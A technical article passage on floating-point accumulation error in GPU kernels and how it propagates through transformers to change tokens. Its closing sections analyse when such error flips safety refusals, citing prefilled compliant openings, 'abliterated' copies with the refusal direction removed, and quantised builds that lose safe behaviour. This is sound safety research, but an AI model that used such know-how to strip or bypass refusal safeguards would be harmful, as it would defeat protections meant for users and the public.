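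The assumption that errors are independent fails most clearly when many terms share the same error. Shi multiplies 4,096 ones by $1 + 3\cdot2^{-9}$, which BF16 has to round up by $2^{-9}$, and adds the results, giving a total that is wrong by exactly 8. If the 4,096 errors are treated as independent, the limit is 1.42, so a test using that limit would reject a correct kernel every time. This error comes from storing the multiplier, so it would remain even if the accumulator were perfect.

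### Truncation with positive products

On average, truncation reduces the magnitude of each term by half a unit in the last place. When the products have the same sign, the total loss grows in proportion to K, and the square-root bound no longer holds. Shi therefore applies worst-case bounds to any accumulator that truncates. Shi based this choice on tests that summed positive inputs at lengths from 256 to 16,384 on an A100 and an RTX PRO 6000. Both chips showed a bias only toward zero.

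Suppose a unit with 13 fractional bits, like the H100's for FP8, adds 4,096 positive products with a mean of 1. After $k$ products the running sum is about $k$. While the sum lies between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, the last place kept is worth $2^{e-13}$, so each product loses half of that, $2^{e-14}$, on average.

| Running sum | Products added | Last place kept | Average loss per product | Total loss |
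|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 512 | 512 | 0.03125 or less | 0.016 or less | 5.3 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 512 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 16 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 64 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,048 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 256 |

The losses come to 341, or 8.3 per cent of the true total, and three quarters of that occurs in the second half of the list. In general,

$$\text{total loss} \approx \sum_{e=0}^{11} 2^e \cdot 2^{e-14} = \frac{4^{12}-1}{3\cdot 2^{14}} \approx \frac{K^2}{3\cdot2^{14}}, \qquad \text{relative loss} \approx \frac{K}{3\cdot 2^{14}}$$

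For this accumulator $u$ is $2^{-13}$, because truncation can cause an error of up to one unit in the last place. With $\lambda = 6$, the probabilistic bound would limit the error to just under 5 per cent, but the average loss is larger than that.

The derivation uses the exact running sum to decide which bits are kept. The computed sum is smaller and reaches 2,048 only after about 2,138 products, which reduces the loss to 8.2 per cent. The mean of 1 is only for convenience. With any other positive mean, the same calculation gives a loss of between 8.3 and 9.4 per cent, depending on where the final total falls between two powers of two. The H100 adds 32 products at a time, but this makes little difference because it truncates each product separately against the running sum.

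A less reliable assumption is that the discarded part of a product is equally likely to be any fraction of the last place. FP8 numbers have few digits, so their products may have little to discard. If all the products were multiples of 1/64, which is plausible for FP8 values near 1, nothing would be lost until the running sum reached 256, and the total loss would be about 7.5 per cent. The sum would be exact if every product were 1.

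The same reasoning gives the error for other accumulators, including one with promotion to FP32 every 128 products, as in DeepSeek's kernels.

| Accumulator, K = 4,096 positive products | Error relative to the total |
|---|---|
| 13 fractional bits, truncation | 8.3% average loss |
| 13 fractional bits, truncation, promotion every 128 products | 0.26% average loss |
| 13 fractional bits, each product rounded to nearest | 0.085% typical error in either direction |
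| 25 fractional bits, truncation | 0.002% average loss |

Promotion helps because the narrow sum restarts from zero each time and never gets far past 128, so K in the formula becomes 128. The third row is hypothetical, since the H100's FP8 unit truncates. With the same 13 bits, rounding to nearest would make the error about a hundred times smaller. The last row assumes products with many digits, such as those of 16-bit inputs. A 25-bit unit would add most FP8 products near 1 without error.

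### Swallowed terms

In the last stretch of the example, where the running sum is above 2,048, any product smaller than 0.25 adds nothing. Numerical analysts call this swamping. It can account for most of the error when the products differ greatly in size.

Suppose one product is 2,048 and the other 4,095 are 0.1875 each. The exact total is about 2,815.8. If the large product comes first, a 13-bit truncating unit returns 2,048, which is 27 per cent too low. If it comes last, the small products have already added up to 762 without loss, and the unit returns 2,810, which is 0.2 per cent too low. The remaining error comes from the 31 small products that share a block with the large one.

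Shi ran a test of this kind on an A100, with one large product and many others below $2^{-24}$ of its size. The chip dropped the small products. The resulting error was up to 1.97 times what an earlier version of Shi's bound allowed, because that version counted truncation error only once per block. The corrected bound counts it for every product.

Rounding to nearest also loses terms, but only those below half a unit in the last place of the running sum, and it compensates by rounding larger fractions up. Keeping the sum in a wider format lowers the threshold. With an FP32 running sum of 2,048, a product is lost only if it is below about 0.00012. Budzinskiy and colleagues give swamping as one reason for the usual practice of quantising the inputs aggressively but adding their products in a wider format.

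### Products of both signs

Truncation moves each product toward zero, so when the signs are mixed, the errors partly cancel and the total can move either way. In *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how this differs from rounding the total toward zero by having two older generations of Nvidia chips add 2 and $-2^{-40}$. Rounding the exact sum toward zero, as IEEE 754 defines it, would give the FP32 number just below 2. The chips returned 2, which is slightly too large, because aligning the small term had shifted out all its bits.

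Suppose instead that the 4,096 products have independent random signs and magnitudes around 1. Positive and negative products partly cancel, so after $k$ products the running sum is typically around $\sqrt{k}$ in magnitude. It ends near 64 rather than 4,096, which makes the last place kept about 64 times finer. With 13 fractional bits, the typical error is about 0.15, or about 0.2 per cent of the typical total, compared with 341 when every product was positive.

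The cancellation is not quite complete. In a positive total, the positive products usually contribute somewhat more than the negative ones and also lose more to truncation, so the result is slightly too small on average. The 0.15 includes this effect.

Rounding down behaves differently because it lowers every term, whatever its sign. Under the same assumptions, a 13-bit unit that rounded each product down would end about 6 below the true total, or nearly a tenth of the typical result. For positive products, rounding down and truncating are the same.

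### Cancellation and relative error

The bounds above limit the error as a share of the summed magnitudes, $\sum|p_i|$. What matters to the next layer is often the error relative to the result, and for that the bound has to be multiplied by

$$\frac{\sum_i |p_i|}{\left|\sum_i p_i\right|}$$

This ratio is 1 when all the products have the same sign. For the 4,096 random-sign products, it is typically about 64. It has no upper limit, because the positive and negative products can cancel almost completely.

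For example, suppose the positive products add up to 1,000.3 and the negative ones to −1,000. With 13 fractional bits, representable values near 1,000 are 0.0625 apart, so truncation turns 1,000.3 into 1,000.25. The computed result is 0.25 instead of 0.3. The error of 0.05 is 0.0025 per cent of the summed magnitudes but 17 per cent of the correct answer.

Cancellation exposes existing error, even when the subtraction itself is exact. It also makes the relative error of a single output hard to interpret, because a correct kernel can have an enormous relative error on an output near zero. This is one reason Shi rejects fixed error tolerances for testing kernels.

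### DeepSeek's measurement in 2024

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a preliminary test of the H800's narrow FP8 sum, in which DeepSeek's engineers multiplied two random matrices with K = 4,096. The maximum relative error was nearly 2 per cent, which they attributed to the limited accumulation precision.

This is much lower than the 8 per cent in the worked example, even though DeepSeek's figure is a maximum and the example's is an average. The likely reason is that the matrices contained both positive and negative numbers, since all-positive entries would have given an average loss of 8 per cent or more at this length. With mixed signs, the typical error would be about 0.2 per cent of a typical output. A large matrix product has millions of outputs, and the biggest error among them could easily be several times the typical one, which would put it between 1 and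 2 per cent.

That estimate assumes DeepSeek divided the errors by the typical size of an output. If it had divided each error by the corresponding output, any output near zero could have pushed the maximum far above 2 per cent. The agreement is therefore only rough, but the measurement is consistent with a 13-bit truncating sum.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* warns that longer sums would have larger errors. The model's hidden state, the list of activations passed from layer to layer, has 7,168 entries. Without promotion, the average loss for a sum of that many positive products would be about 15 per cent.

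DeepSeek's later results do not show how much this error would have affected the finished model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that FP8 training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 per cent relative to BF16. It credits both high-precision accumulation, which reduces accumulation error, and fine-grained quantisation, which reduces storage error, so the figure does not separate their effects.

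### Replacing truncation with rounding to nearest

Ootomo and Yokota (2022), in *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores*, came closer to isolating the accumulator. They wanted FP32 accuracy from a matrix unit that accepts only FP16 inputs. An earlier method by Markidis and colleagues split each FP32 number into an FP16 number and an FP16 remainder, multiplied all the parts and added the results. This worked for short sums, but on longer ones the error grew until the method was no more accurate than plain FP16 inputs.

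The split method stores each FP32 number as two FP16 numbers, which cannot always hold every digit, but this loss cannot be the main source of the method's error. Ootomo and Yokota calculated that the pair preserves 22.75 of the 23 stored significand bits on average. They then removed the last bit from ordinary FP32 inputs, which leaves 22.5 bits on average, and multiplied those inputs on the GPU's regular FP32 cores. The result was more accurate than the split method's, even though the inputs were less precise.

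Next they wrote two software versions of the matrix unit. Both kept the same number of bits during the additions, and they differed only in how they rounded after adding new products to the running sum. One rounded to nearest and the other truncated. Both multiplied the same matrices of random values between −1 and 1. The version that rounded to nearest was as accurate as ordinary FP32 multiplication, while the truncating version reproduced the larger error of the real hardware.

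Truncation mattered here even with inputs of both signs because it acted on the running sum after every block, as well as on the individual products. Truncating a product can push the total up or down, but truncating the running sum always pulls it toward zero. A running sum tends to keep its sign for many steps, so these losses accumulate. The 13-bit FP8 example mostly avoids this loss because each term is already cut to the last place the register can hold, and converting the total usually removes nothing more.

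The solution on a real A100 was to give the matrix unit a running sum of zero each time, then add its output to the true running sum on the regular cores, which round to nearest. This restored FP32 accuracy. The unit still truncated inside each block, so repeatedly truncating the running sum must have caused most of the error.

This is one of the cleanest comparisons of two rounding rules, with the inputs and the width held fixed. However, it measured the error of matrix products and did not use a language model.

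The improvement also isn't guaranteed for every input. Valpey and colleagues used an automated theorem prover to search for exceptions and found one in under five minutes. In it, the products inside the block add up to $1 + 2^{-24}$ and the running sum is $2^{-24}$. Adding everything inside the unit gives the exact answer, $1 + 2^{-23}$, because the unit does not normalise until the end. Ootomo and Yokota's method must convert the block's total to FP32 first, which cuts it to 1, and adding $2^{-24}$ leaves it at 1. Valpey and colleagues stress that this does not make the method worse overall.

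### Block size and order

With rounding to nearest, the worst-case bound depends on the largest number of roundings that any one product goes through, which is about 4,096 in a chain of 4,096 additions. If a kernel adds neighbouring products in pairs, then adds pairs of those sums, and so on, each product goes through only 12 additions, and the bound falls from about $4{,}096u$ to $12u$. Splitting the list into 64 groups of 64 and then adding the group totals gives about $128u$.

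Kernel authors can choose any of these orders, so a bound used for testing has to hold for all of them. Shi's bound does because adding K numbers takes at most K additions in any order. However, the bound is no tighter for a kernel that uses a more accurate order.

A matrix unit also shortens the chain, because it converts its total only once per block. On Nvidia chips, truncating each term during alignment removes most of this advantage from the worst-case bound. For blocks of $b$ products, Shi counts

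$$K + 2\left\lceil \frac{K}{b} \right\rceil$$

truncations. That is 5,120 for the A100, where $b$ is 8, and 4,608 for the RTX PRO 6000, where it is 16. Doubling the block size reduces the bound by only a tenth.

Software adds another level of grouping, which can matter much more on the H100. PyTorch's *Some Matrix Multiplication Engines Are Not As Accurate As We Thought* describes a test kernel that divides each list into tiles. The matrix unit adds the products within each tile, and the kernel adds the tile totals in FP32. A tile of 128 needs four of the H100's FP8 instructions, and PyTorch confirmed that the sum passed between them keeps only 13 fractional bits.

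The tile length therefore sets how many products go into the narrow sum before promotion. In the positive-product example, tiles of 128 lose 0.26 per cent, tiles of 256 lose 0.52 per cent, and tiles of 512 lose about 1 per cent. Developers often leave the tile length to an autotuner, a program that times several settings and keeps the fastest. PyTorch advises users who need accuracy to try reducing the tile length to 128 if the autotuner picks 256 or 512.

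Another speed setting can determine which of the H100's two FP8 routes a kernel uses. When PyTorch set the number of thread groups in the kernel to two, the compiler switched from the native FP8 unit to the FP16 unit. A model's file would not have recorded this change.

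## How the error travels through a transformer to the next token

The output of each dot product becomes an input to the next operation, and a model carries out dozens of these operations in sequence before it chooses a token. Some shrink an incoming error and others enlarge it. The final step picks the highest-scoring token, so the error either disappears or results in a different token.

### The dot products in one layer

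DistilGPT-2, an open model, is small enough to go through in full. It has six layers and represents each token as a hidden state of 768 numbers (Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro, 2026, *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*). Each layer updates the hidden state twice, first with attention and then with a feed-forward block.

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Three projections turn the hidden state into a query, a key and a value, which the model splits among 12 heads of 64 numbers each. Each head takes the dot product of the new token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one attention score per token. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the head uses to average the values. An output projection then combines the heads' outputs.

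The feed-forward block expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the GELU function to each one, and projects them back down to 768. After the last layer, the output layer computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

| Operation | K | Dot products per new token |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 768 | 2,304 |
| Attention scores | 64 | 12 for each token in the context |
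| Attention-weighted sum of values | number of tokens in the context | 768 |
| Attention output projection | 768 | 768 |
| Feed-forward block, first half | 768 | 3,072 |
| Feed-forward block, second half | 3,072 | 768 |
| Output layer (once, after the last layer) | 768 | 50,257 |

The second half of the feed-forward block has the longest fixed-length sums, four times as long as most others. Only the weighted sum of values gets longer as the conversation continues. A longer conversation also means more attention scores, but each score is still a sum of 64 products.

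In a model that accepts very long texts, the weighted sum can have hundreds of thousands of terms. Softmax usually gives nearly all the weight to a few tokens, which makes the length less of a problem. Budzinskiy and colleagues consider a million tokens of which only about a hundred have weights large enough to register in an FP32 sum. Their error bound for the sum inside softmax is then about 140 times the unit roundoff, rather than a million times. Rounding drops the other terms from the running sum, but they are negligible.

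### What enlarges or shrinks an error

Each attention or feed-forward block adds its result to the hidden state that it received:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + F(N(x))$$

Here $N$ is a normalisation step and $F$ is the block's computation. The running total $x$ is called the residual stream. Nothing recomputes or rescales the stream between layers, so an error that enters it stays there. Every later block also reads the slightly wrong stream and computes a slightly wrong update from it.

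Normalisation rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each block processes it, so an error's effect on the block depends on the error's size relative to the hidden state. An error of 0.01 has a tenth of the effect in a hidden state of size 100 that it has in one of size 10. The hidden state usually grows with depth, which makes later blocks less sensitive to an early error. Budzinskiy and colleagues conclude that a transformer's numerical stability depends on the size of its weights relative to the growth of the hidden state.

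Unusually large activations make both storage and addition less precise, but they can also limit error growth in attention. A single huge entry dominates the normalisation, which shrinks all the other entries, and in Budzinskiy and colleagues' analysis this can greatly reduce how much attention enlarges an existing error. LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it rescales, so its own rounding error depends on how large the entries are after the subtraction. RMSNorm, which most newer models use, skips the subtraction and stays accurate for any input.

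Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so an error that raises every score equally has no effect. The effect of other errors depends on how evenly the weights are spread. If two tokens have equal scores, raising one score by 0.1 changes their weights from 50 per cent each to about 52.5 and 47.5 per cent. If one token's score is already 8 higher than the other's, the same error changes the weights by less than 0.01 percentage points.

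Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, tested how much this matters. They ran GPT-2 XL in FP32 but simulated a low-precision accumulator for the attention scores alone. If a score $y$ has a softmax weight of $z$, a small relative error in the score changes the weights by a total of about

$$2z(1-z)\,|y|$$

times that error. They recomputed a score in FP32 only when this factor was above a threshold. Recomputing 0.3 per cent of the scores brought the model's next-token probabilities 12 times closer to those of the full FP32 model, and recomputing 7.6 per cent brought them 385 times closer. Recomputing the same number of scores at random made no difference. Nor did it help to choose the scores whose products cancelled most, although those sums have the largest relative errors. The error in a sum is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model unless one also knows what the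 next operation does with it.

This experiment comes unusually close to isolating the accumulator's effect in a working language model, because the stored numbers stay the same and only the precision of the additions changes. It measured next-token probabilities but did not count refusals.

Rounding between operations also changes the size of an error. A matrix unit may produce an FP32 sum, but the kernel usually rounds it to 16 bits before the next operation. Most small accumulation errors disappear at this point. Occasionally, one pushes a sum across the midpoint between two 16-bit values and becomes much larger. BF16 values near 10 are 0.0625 apart, so an error of 0.001 that moves a sum from 10.031 to 10.032 changes the rounded result from 10 to 10.0625.

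Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, observed this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They varied only the number of prompts the GPU processed together, which changes the order in which kernels add products, and measured the change in the gap between the top two logits. In about half of the cases the gap did not change. The smallest nonzero change was 0.0078 in FP16 and 0.0625 in BF16, which matches each format's spacing between neighbouring values for logits between 8 and 16. Typical changes were also about eight times larger in BF16. The order of addition caused the changes, but the storage format determined their size, so the two kinds of error are hard to separate in a running model.

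### The cast inside FP8 attention

FP8 attention adds another rounding step between softmax and the weighted sum of values. To compute that sum on the FP8 matrix unit, the kernel has to convert the softmax weights to E4M3. This rounds any weight below $2^{-10}$ (about 0.001) to zero, and even exact accumulation can't recover it.

*P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention* (Lau, 2026) explains when this happens. Trained models tend to give the first few tokens of any text very high attention scores, a pattern called an attention sink. Attention kernels process the context in blocks and express each weight relative to the highest score so far. If the kernel starts at the beginning of the text, the sink sets that maximum immediately. An ordinary token whose score is 8 lower then has a relative weight of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.00034, which E4M3 rounds to zero. The kernel can avoid this by multiplying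 the weights by 256 before the conversion and dividing the result by 256 afterwards. The value to store is then 0.0859, which E4M3 can represent almost exactly.

One such weight hardly matters, but a long context contains thousands of them. Lau simulated a context of 4,096 tokens with sink scores about 7 above the average. The unscaled conversion zeroed 82 per cent of the weights outside the sink, and the tokens outside the sink held 52 per cent of the total attention. Lau multiplies these figures to estimate that 42 per cent of the total attention is lost. That estimate is too high, because the zeroed weights are the smallest ones. Under Lau's own assumptions about the scores, the loss is closer to a quarter.

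The mean squared error of the attention output was 3.4 times that of the best kernels at 4,096 tokens and 10.5 times at 16,384. Every version in the comparison added its products in FP32, so the accumulator did not cause the difference. Multiplying by 256 solves the problem, and so does processing the context from the end so that the attention sink comes last.

Production kernels handle this in different ways. FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 use both solutions. FlashInfer also starts from the end but multiplies by 448, which gave 10 to 15 per cent more squared error than 256 in Lau's simulations. SageAttention2++ multiplies by only 112 because it accumulates in FP16, so a narrow accumulator can also restrict how the inputs are stored.

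It is unclear how much the conversion affects a model's replies. Lau kept the queries, keys and values in FP32 and measured only the attention output. He warns that a better conversion may help little when those inputs are in FP8 too.

### Why worst-case bounds do not predict behaviour

In principle, one could combine all these effects into a bound on the final error. Budzinskiy and colleagues do this one block at a time. If $e_m$ is the largest possible error after block $m$, then to a first approximation

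$$e_m \le \Lambda_m\, e_{m-1} + \Psi_m$$

where $\Psi_m$ is the new rounding error from the block and $\Lambda_m$ is the most by which the block could enlarge the error that it received. The enlargement factors multiply from block to block. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and therefore 96 blocks, so if each block could double the error, the bound would allow an early error to grow by a factor of $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$.

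The model's trained weights give factors well above 2. Yet when Budzinskiy and colleagues compared FP32 inference with FP64 inference on 100 texts, the error grew only slowly with depth. They call their bound "practically vacuous" for this model. The error would reach the bound only if, on leaving every block, it pointed in the direction that the next block enlarges most.

Even a bound on a single sum can be far too loose. For the longest sums in DistilGPT-2, rounded to nearest with 7 significand bits, Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro calculate that the standard bound allows an error 24 billion times the sum of the terms' magnitudes. When they computed those sums with 7 bits in all six layers, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, rose by about 5 per cent.

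### Two rounding rules in a small GPT-2

Predicting a model's behaviour therefore requires experiments on the model itself. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro compared rounding to nearest with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 10.75 has a 75% chance of becoming 11 and a 25% chance of becoming 10. The errors average zero, but a single error can be almost the full gap between adjacent values, while rounding to nearest is off by at most half that gap.

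They emulated both rules in DistilGPT-2. In one part of the model at a time, they rounded the result of every elementary operation, including each multiplication and addition, to a chosen number of significand bits. The rest of the model kept 24 bits. They then measured perplexity on 1,020 next-token predictions from Wikipedia text, where the full-precision model scored 62.51.

| Part with reduced precision | Significand bits | Round to nearest | Stochastic rounding |
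|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks | 6 | 137.93 | 71.97 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 8 | 63.75 | 62.69 |
| Feed-forward blocks, second half only | 6 | 79.64 | 66.24 |
| Attention scores and weighted sums | 4 | 65.90 | 71.26 |
| Output layer | 6 | 519.18 | 5,054 |
| Output layer | 8 | 93.60 | 135.56 |
| Whole model | 8 | 97.68 | 139.27 |

Stochastic rounding was much better than rounding to nearest in the feed-forward blocks and much worse at the output layer, partly because their inputs differ. The second half of a feed-forward block receives the output of the GELU function, which never goes below about −0.17, so most of its large inputs are positive. Errors from rounding to nearest can then build up in one direction, which stochastic rounding prevents. The output layer's inputs have just been centred on zero by normalisation, so errors from rounding to nearest mostly cancel already, and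 stochastic rounding only makes each one larger.

The other part of the reason is what happens to the error afterwards. Let $\Delta_j$ be the error in the logit of token $j$, and $p_j$ the probability that the model gives that token. For small errors, the shift in the model's predictions adds approximately this much to its loss, the logarithm of perplexity:

$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_j p_j\Delta_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j p_j\Delta_j\Big)^2\Big]$$

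This is half the variance of the errors across the tokens to which the model assigns substantial probability. It is zero if every logit moves by the same amount.

With 6 bits, stochastic rounding in the second half of the feed-forward blocks disturbed the logits more than rounding in the output layer did (a root mean square of 6.23 compared with 4.27). But the resulting penalty was only 0.083, compared with 4.6 for the output layer, because the feed-forward errors moved most logits together. This is probably because they enter a hidden state of 768 numbers that all 50,257 logits share, whereas rounding in the output layer gives each logit a separate error. A shift common to all logits also doesn't affect which token is chosen, because the margins between logits stay the same.

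Systematic errors also compounded more from layer to layer. With 4 bits in the second half of the first feed-forward block alone, perplexity was almost equal under the two rules, at 85.13 for rounding to nearest and 83.24 for stochastic rounding. With all six blocks reduced, it was about 1,930 for rounding to nearest and about 460 for stochastic rounding.

BF16 has eight bits of precision, so the table suggests that a BF16 running sum would do little harm in the feed-forward blocks but would raise perplexity by half at the output layer. With FP16's 11 bits at the output layer, perplexity was 63.00. GPU kernels normally use wider sums than either, and hardware support for stochastic rounding is mostly limited to converting between formats. The study covers only one small model and one passage of text. It did not test truncation, which would probably do relatively more harm in the feed-forward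 blocks because its errors are more systematic than those of rounding to nearest.

### When the top token changes

Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. If $v_1$ is the leading token and $\Delta$ again denotes the errors, another token $v$ overtakes it when

$$\Delta(v) - \Delta(v_1) > z(v_1) - z(v)$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the two original logits in $z$, which is the margin when the competing token is the runner-up. The left-hand side is the difference between the errors in those logits, so any error common to both cancels.

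Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and task, produced different text in the two formats, although repeated runs in either format were identical. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts diverged.

Most of the disagreement between the BF16 and FP16 copies of TinyLlama probably comes from rounding results to 16 bits between operations, which is eight times coarser in BF16. The weights explain only a small part of it, since agreement rose from 41 to 88 per cent when both copies kept their 16-bit weights but computed in FP32. The accumulator is probably not the main cause either, because Nvidia chips of that generation add BF16 and FP16 products with the same precision.

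Du and colleagues then traced the error through all 22 layers and found that it was no larger for the prompts that diverged. In the last layer, the hidden states differed between the formats by 1.02 for these prompts and by 1.14 for the prompts that agreed. The margins were much smaller for the diverging prompts, at 0.039 compared with 5.73 for the others. In 30 of the 59 divergences, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

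Du and colleagues attribute most of the harmful error to the output layer, partly because the total error grows about fivefold there, from 0.92 to 4.63. Most of that growth occurs because TinyLlama has 32,000 logits but only 2,048 numbers in its hidden state. The error per number rises only from 0.020 to 0.026. Better evidence is that recomputing the output layer in FP32 whenever the margin fell below 0.001 raised agreement from 41 to 63 per cent. In 29 of the 59 divergences the margin was above that threshold, and Du and colleagues attribute these to error from earlier layers. When one copy ran every linear layer in FP8, the same repair raised agreement by only one percentage point, because the hidden states differed too much before they reached the output layer.

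Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batching test comes closer to isolating the effect of addition order, since both runs use the same number format. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16 on 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, or 0.19 per cent, whereas running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

| Margin between the top two tokens | Choices | Flips |
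|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 |
| Above 0.1 | 30,077 | 0 |

Every flip had a margin below 0.05, but 96 per cent of the choices with margins that small stayed the same. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also checked whether other factors, including batch size, position in the text and how widely attention was spread, predicted the size of the disturbance. None of these changed it by more than a factor of about 1.4, whereas switching from FP16 to BF16 changed it by a factor of eight. Repeating the test on an L4 GPU produced 45 flips in FP16, 320 in BF16 and none in FP32.

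The limit of 0.05 applies only to this FP16 test. A BF16 version of the model, fine-tuned on mathematics problems as a baseline for training intended to widen margins, flipped at margins of up to 0.5.

Flip rates also depend on the shape of the matrices, because software libraries use the shape to choose the order of addition. In BF16, with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the margin in about 54 per cent of choices, but batches of 32 changed none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size changed any margins. A developer who tested only at that length would wrongly conclude that batching has no effect.

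### From one token to the whole reply

A flipped token becomes part of the input used to predict the next one. Before the first flip, two runs have the same text, and their hidden states differ only by rounding error. After it, the texts differ, so the hidden states differ as much as they would for any two prompts that differ by a word. If one solution starts with "First" and the other with "Let", exact arithmetic from then on would not make them the same.

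Small flip rates add up over a reply. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, batching changed about 0.65 per cent of token choices, and replies averaged 119 tokens. If tokens flipped independently at that rate, about 54 per cent of replies would contain at least one flip. In the measurements, 53.8 per cent of replies diverged.

Different wording often leads to the same result. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems in BF16 and FP16, only 26 per cent of the answers had identical text, but 98 per cent had the same outcome when run. Correctness changed more often in mathematics, where 19 of 100 answers were right in one format and wrong in the other. Nine were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so overall accuracy differed by just one percentage point. Kaya's 8-bit builds showed the same pattern for refusals.

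The position of the first flip also matters, because the first few words of a reply usually show whether it is a refusal. Of TinyLlama's 59 diverging mathematics answers, 4 diverged at the first token and another 10 within the next ten tokens.

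## What makes a refusal easy or hard to flip

An error flips a refusal only if it shifts the choice between refusing and complying by more than the margin between them. Two findings about chat models, from 2024 and 2025, help show where in the reply and in the activations the model makes that choice.

### The opening tokens

In 2025, Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety alignment should be made more than just a few tokens deep* that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has begun to comply is much more likely to continue. In Kaya's tests, Qwen2.5-3B almost never fulfilled a plainly harmful request when it generated its own opening. When Kaya prefilled eight tokens of a compliant reply, the judge marked 18 per cent of the BF16 model's replies as harmful.

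Numerical error therefore matters most while the model generates the first few tokens of its reply. At the 0.19 per cent flip rate that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured for batching in FP16, a 119-token reply has about a 20 per cent chance of containing a flipped token, but the chance of one in the first five tokens is only about 1 per cent. Most flips would come too late to turn a refusal into compliance. That rate came from ordinary text, though, and a prompt that makes refusal and compliance about equally likely could have a much smaller margin at the first token.

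The first token's scores come from the pass that processes the whole prompt. That pass multiplies much larger matrices than the later steps, which produce one token each, so the software may choose a different kernel for it. If a service uses two kernels with different accumulators, the one that processes the prompt probably matters more for refusal.

### One direction in the activations

Arditi and colleagues reported the other finding in *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction* (2024). They average a model's hidden states for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless prompts. When the resulting direction is scaled to length 1, its dot product with a hidden state measures how far the state leans toward refusing. Removing the direction from a model produces an "abliterated" copy that seldom refuses. Kaya used such copies to write the compliant openings for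 the prefilling test.

Later work by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, describes a small set of directions instead of a single one, acting mainly in the earliest output tokens. They also found that some models lose refusals abruptly when the attention cache has too few bits. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) reports that quantisation can also rotate the refusal direction slightly, by more than sampling noise explains.

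If a single direction $r$ decides refusal, only the part of an error that lies along $r$ matters. An error $e$ in the hidden state changes the refusal score by $r \cdot e$. If $e$ points in a random direction among $d$ dimensions, this change is typically about

$$\frac{\lVert e\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

Du and colleagues found that TinyLlama's last-layer hidden states in BF16 and FP16 differed by a vector of length about 1. Because the hidden state has 2,048 numbers, an error of that length in a random direction would change the refusal score by about 0.02. An error entirely along the refusal direction would change it by about 1, or 45 times as much.

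Random error should therefore have little effect on refusal. Every prompt depends on the same direction, so a systematic error along it would push all their scores the same way and could have a large effect. However, the direction does not fully explain refusal, since several of Kaya's builds moved along it without complying more or less often.

### Measuring the margin

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) defines a refusal margin using only the first token's logits. The margin is the highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal minus the highest among tokens that begin an affirmative reply.

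The refusal margin, which is the logit gap between the likeliest token that begins a refusal and the likeliest that begins a compliant answer, can differ a great deal from the gap between the top two tokens. Suppose "Sorry" has a logit of 20, "Unfortunately" 19.9 and "Sure" 18. The top two tokens are only 0.1 apart, so a small error could change the first word, but both begin a refusal. The refusal margin is the gap of 2 between "Sorry" and "Sure". A common opening such as "I" is harder to classify because it can begin either "I can't" or "I'd be happy to".

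For the same reason, first-token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible first tokens, is a poor substitute for the margin. The self-published *Technical Report 146* found almost no correlation (0.08) between this entropy and the loss of safe behaviour in quantised builds. AWQ increased entropy and GPTQ reduced it, yet both quantisation methods produced builds that had become less safe while their general quality looked intact.

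### The flip probability

Let $m$ be the refusal margin, positive if the original model refuses and negative if it complies. Suppose that numerical error adds a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Under greedy decoding, the choice flips when the error is larger than the margin and has the opposite sign, which gives

$$P(\text{flip}\mid m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

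where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

With $s = 0.2$, a refusal with a margin of 1 is five standard deviations from the boundary, so the probability of a flip is $\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 in 10 million. With a margin of 0.1, the probability is $\Phi(-0.5)$, or about 31 per cent, which is roughly a million times higher.

The chance of a flip depends only on the ratio of margin to noise, so with $s = 2$ the 31 per cent applies to a margin of 1. Noise that large is realistic for 4-bit weights. In one case discussed below, the changes that 4-bit storage made to the gap between two answer tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 2.15. By contrast, batching in FP16 flipped no choice with a margin above 0.05 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

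Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives the flip rate over many decisions. If $\rho$ is the share of decisions per unit of margin just above zero, then for small errors

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac12\,\rho\;\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon|$$

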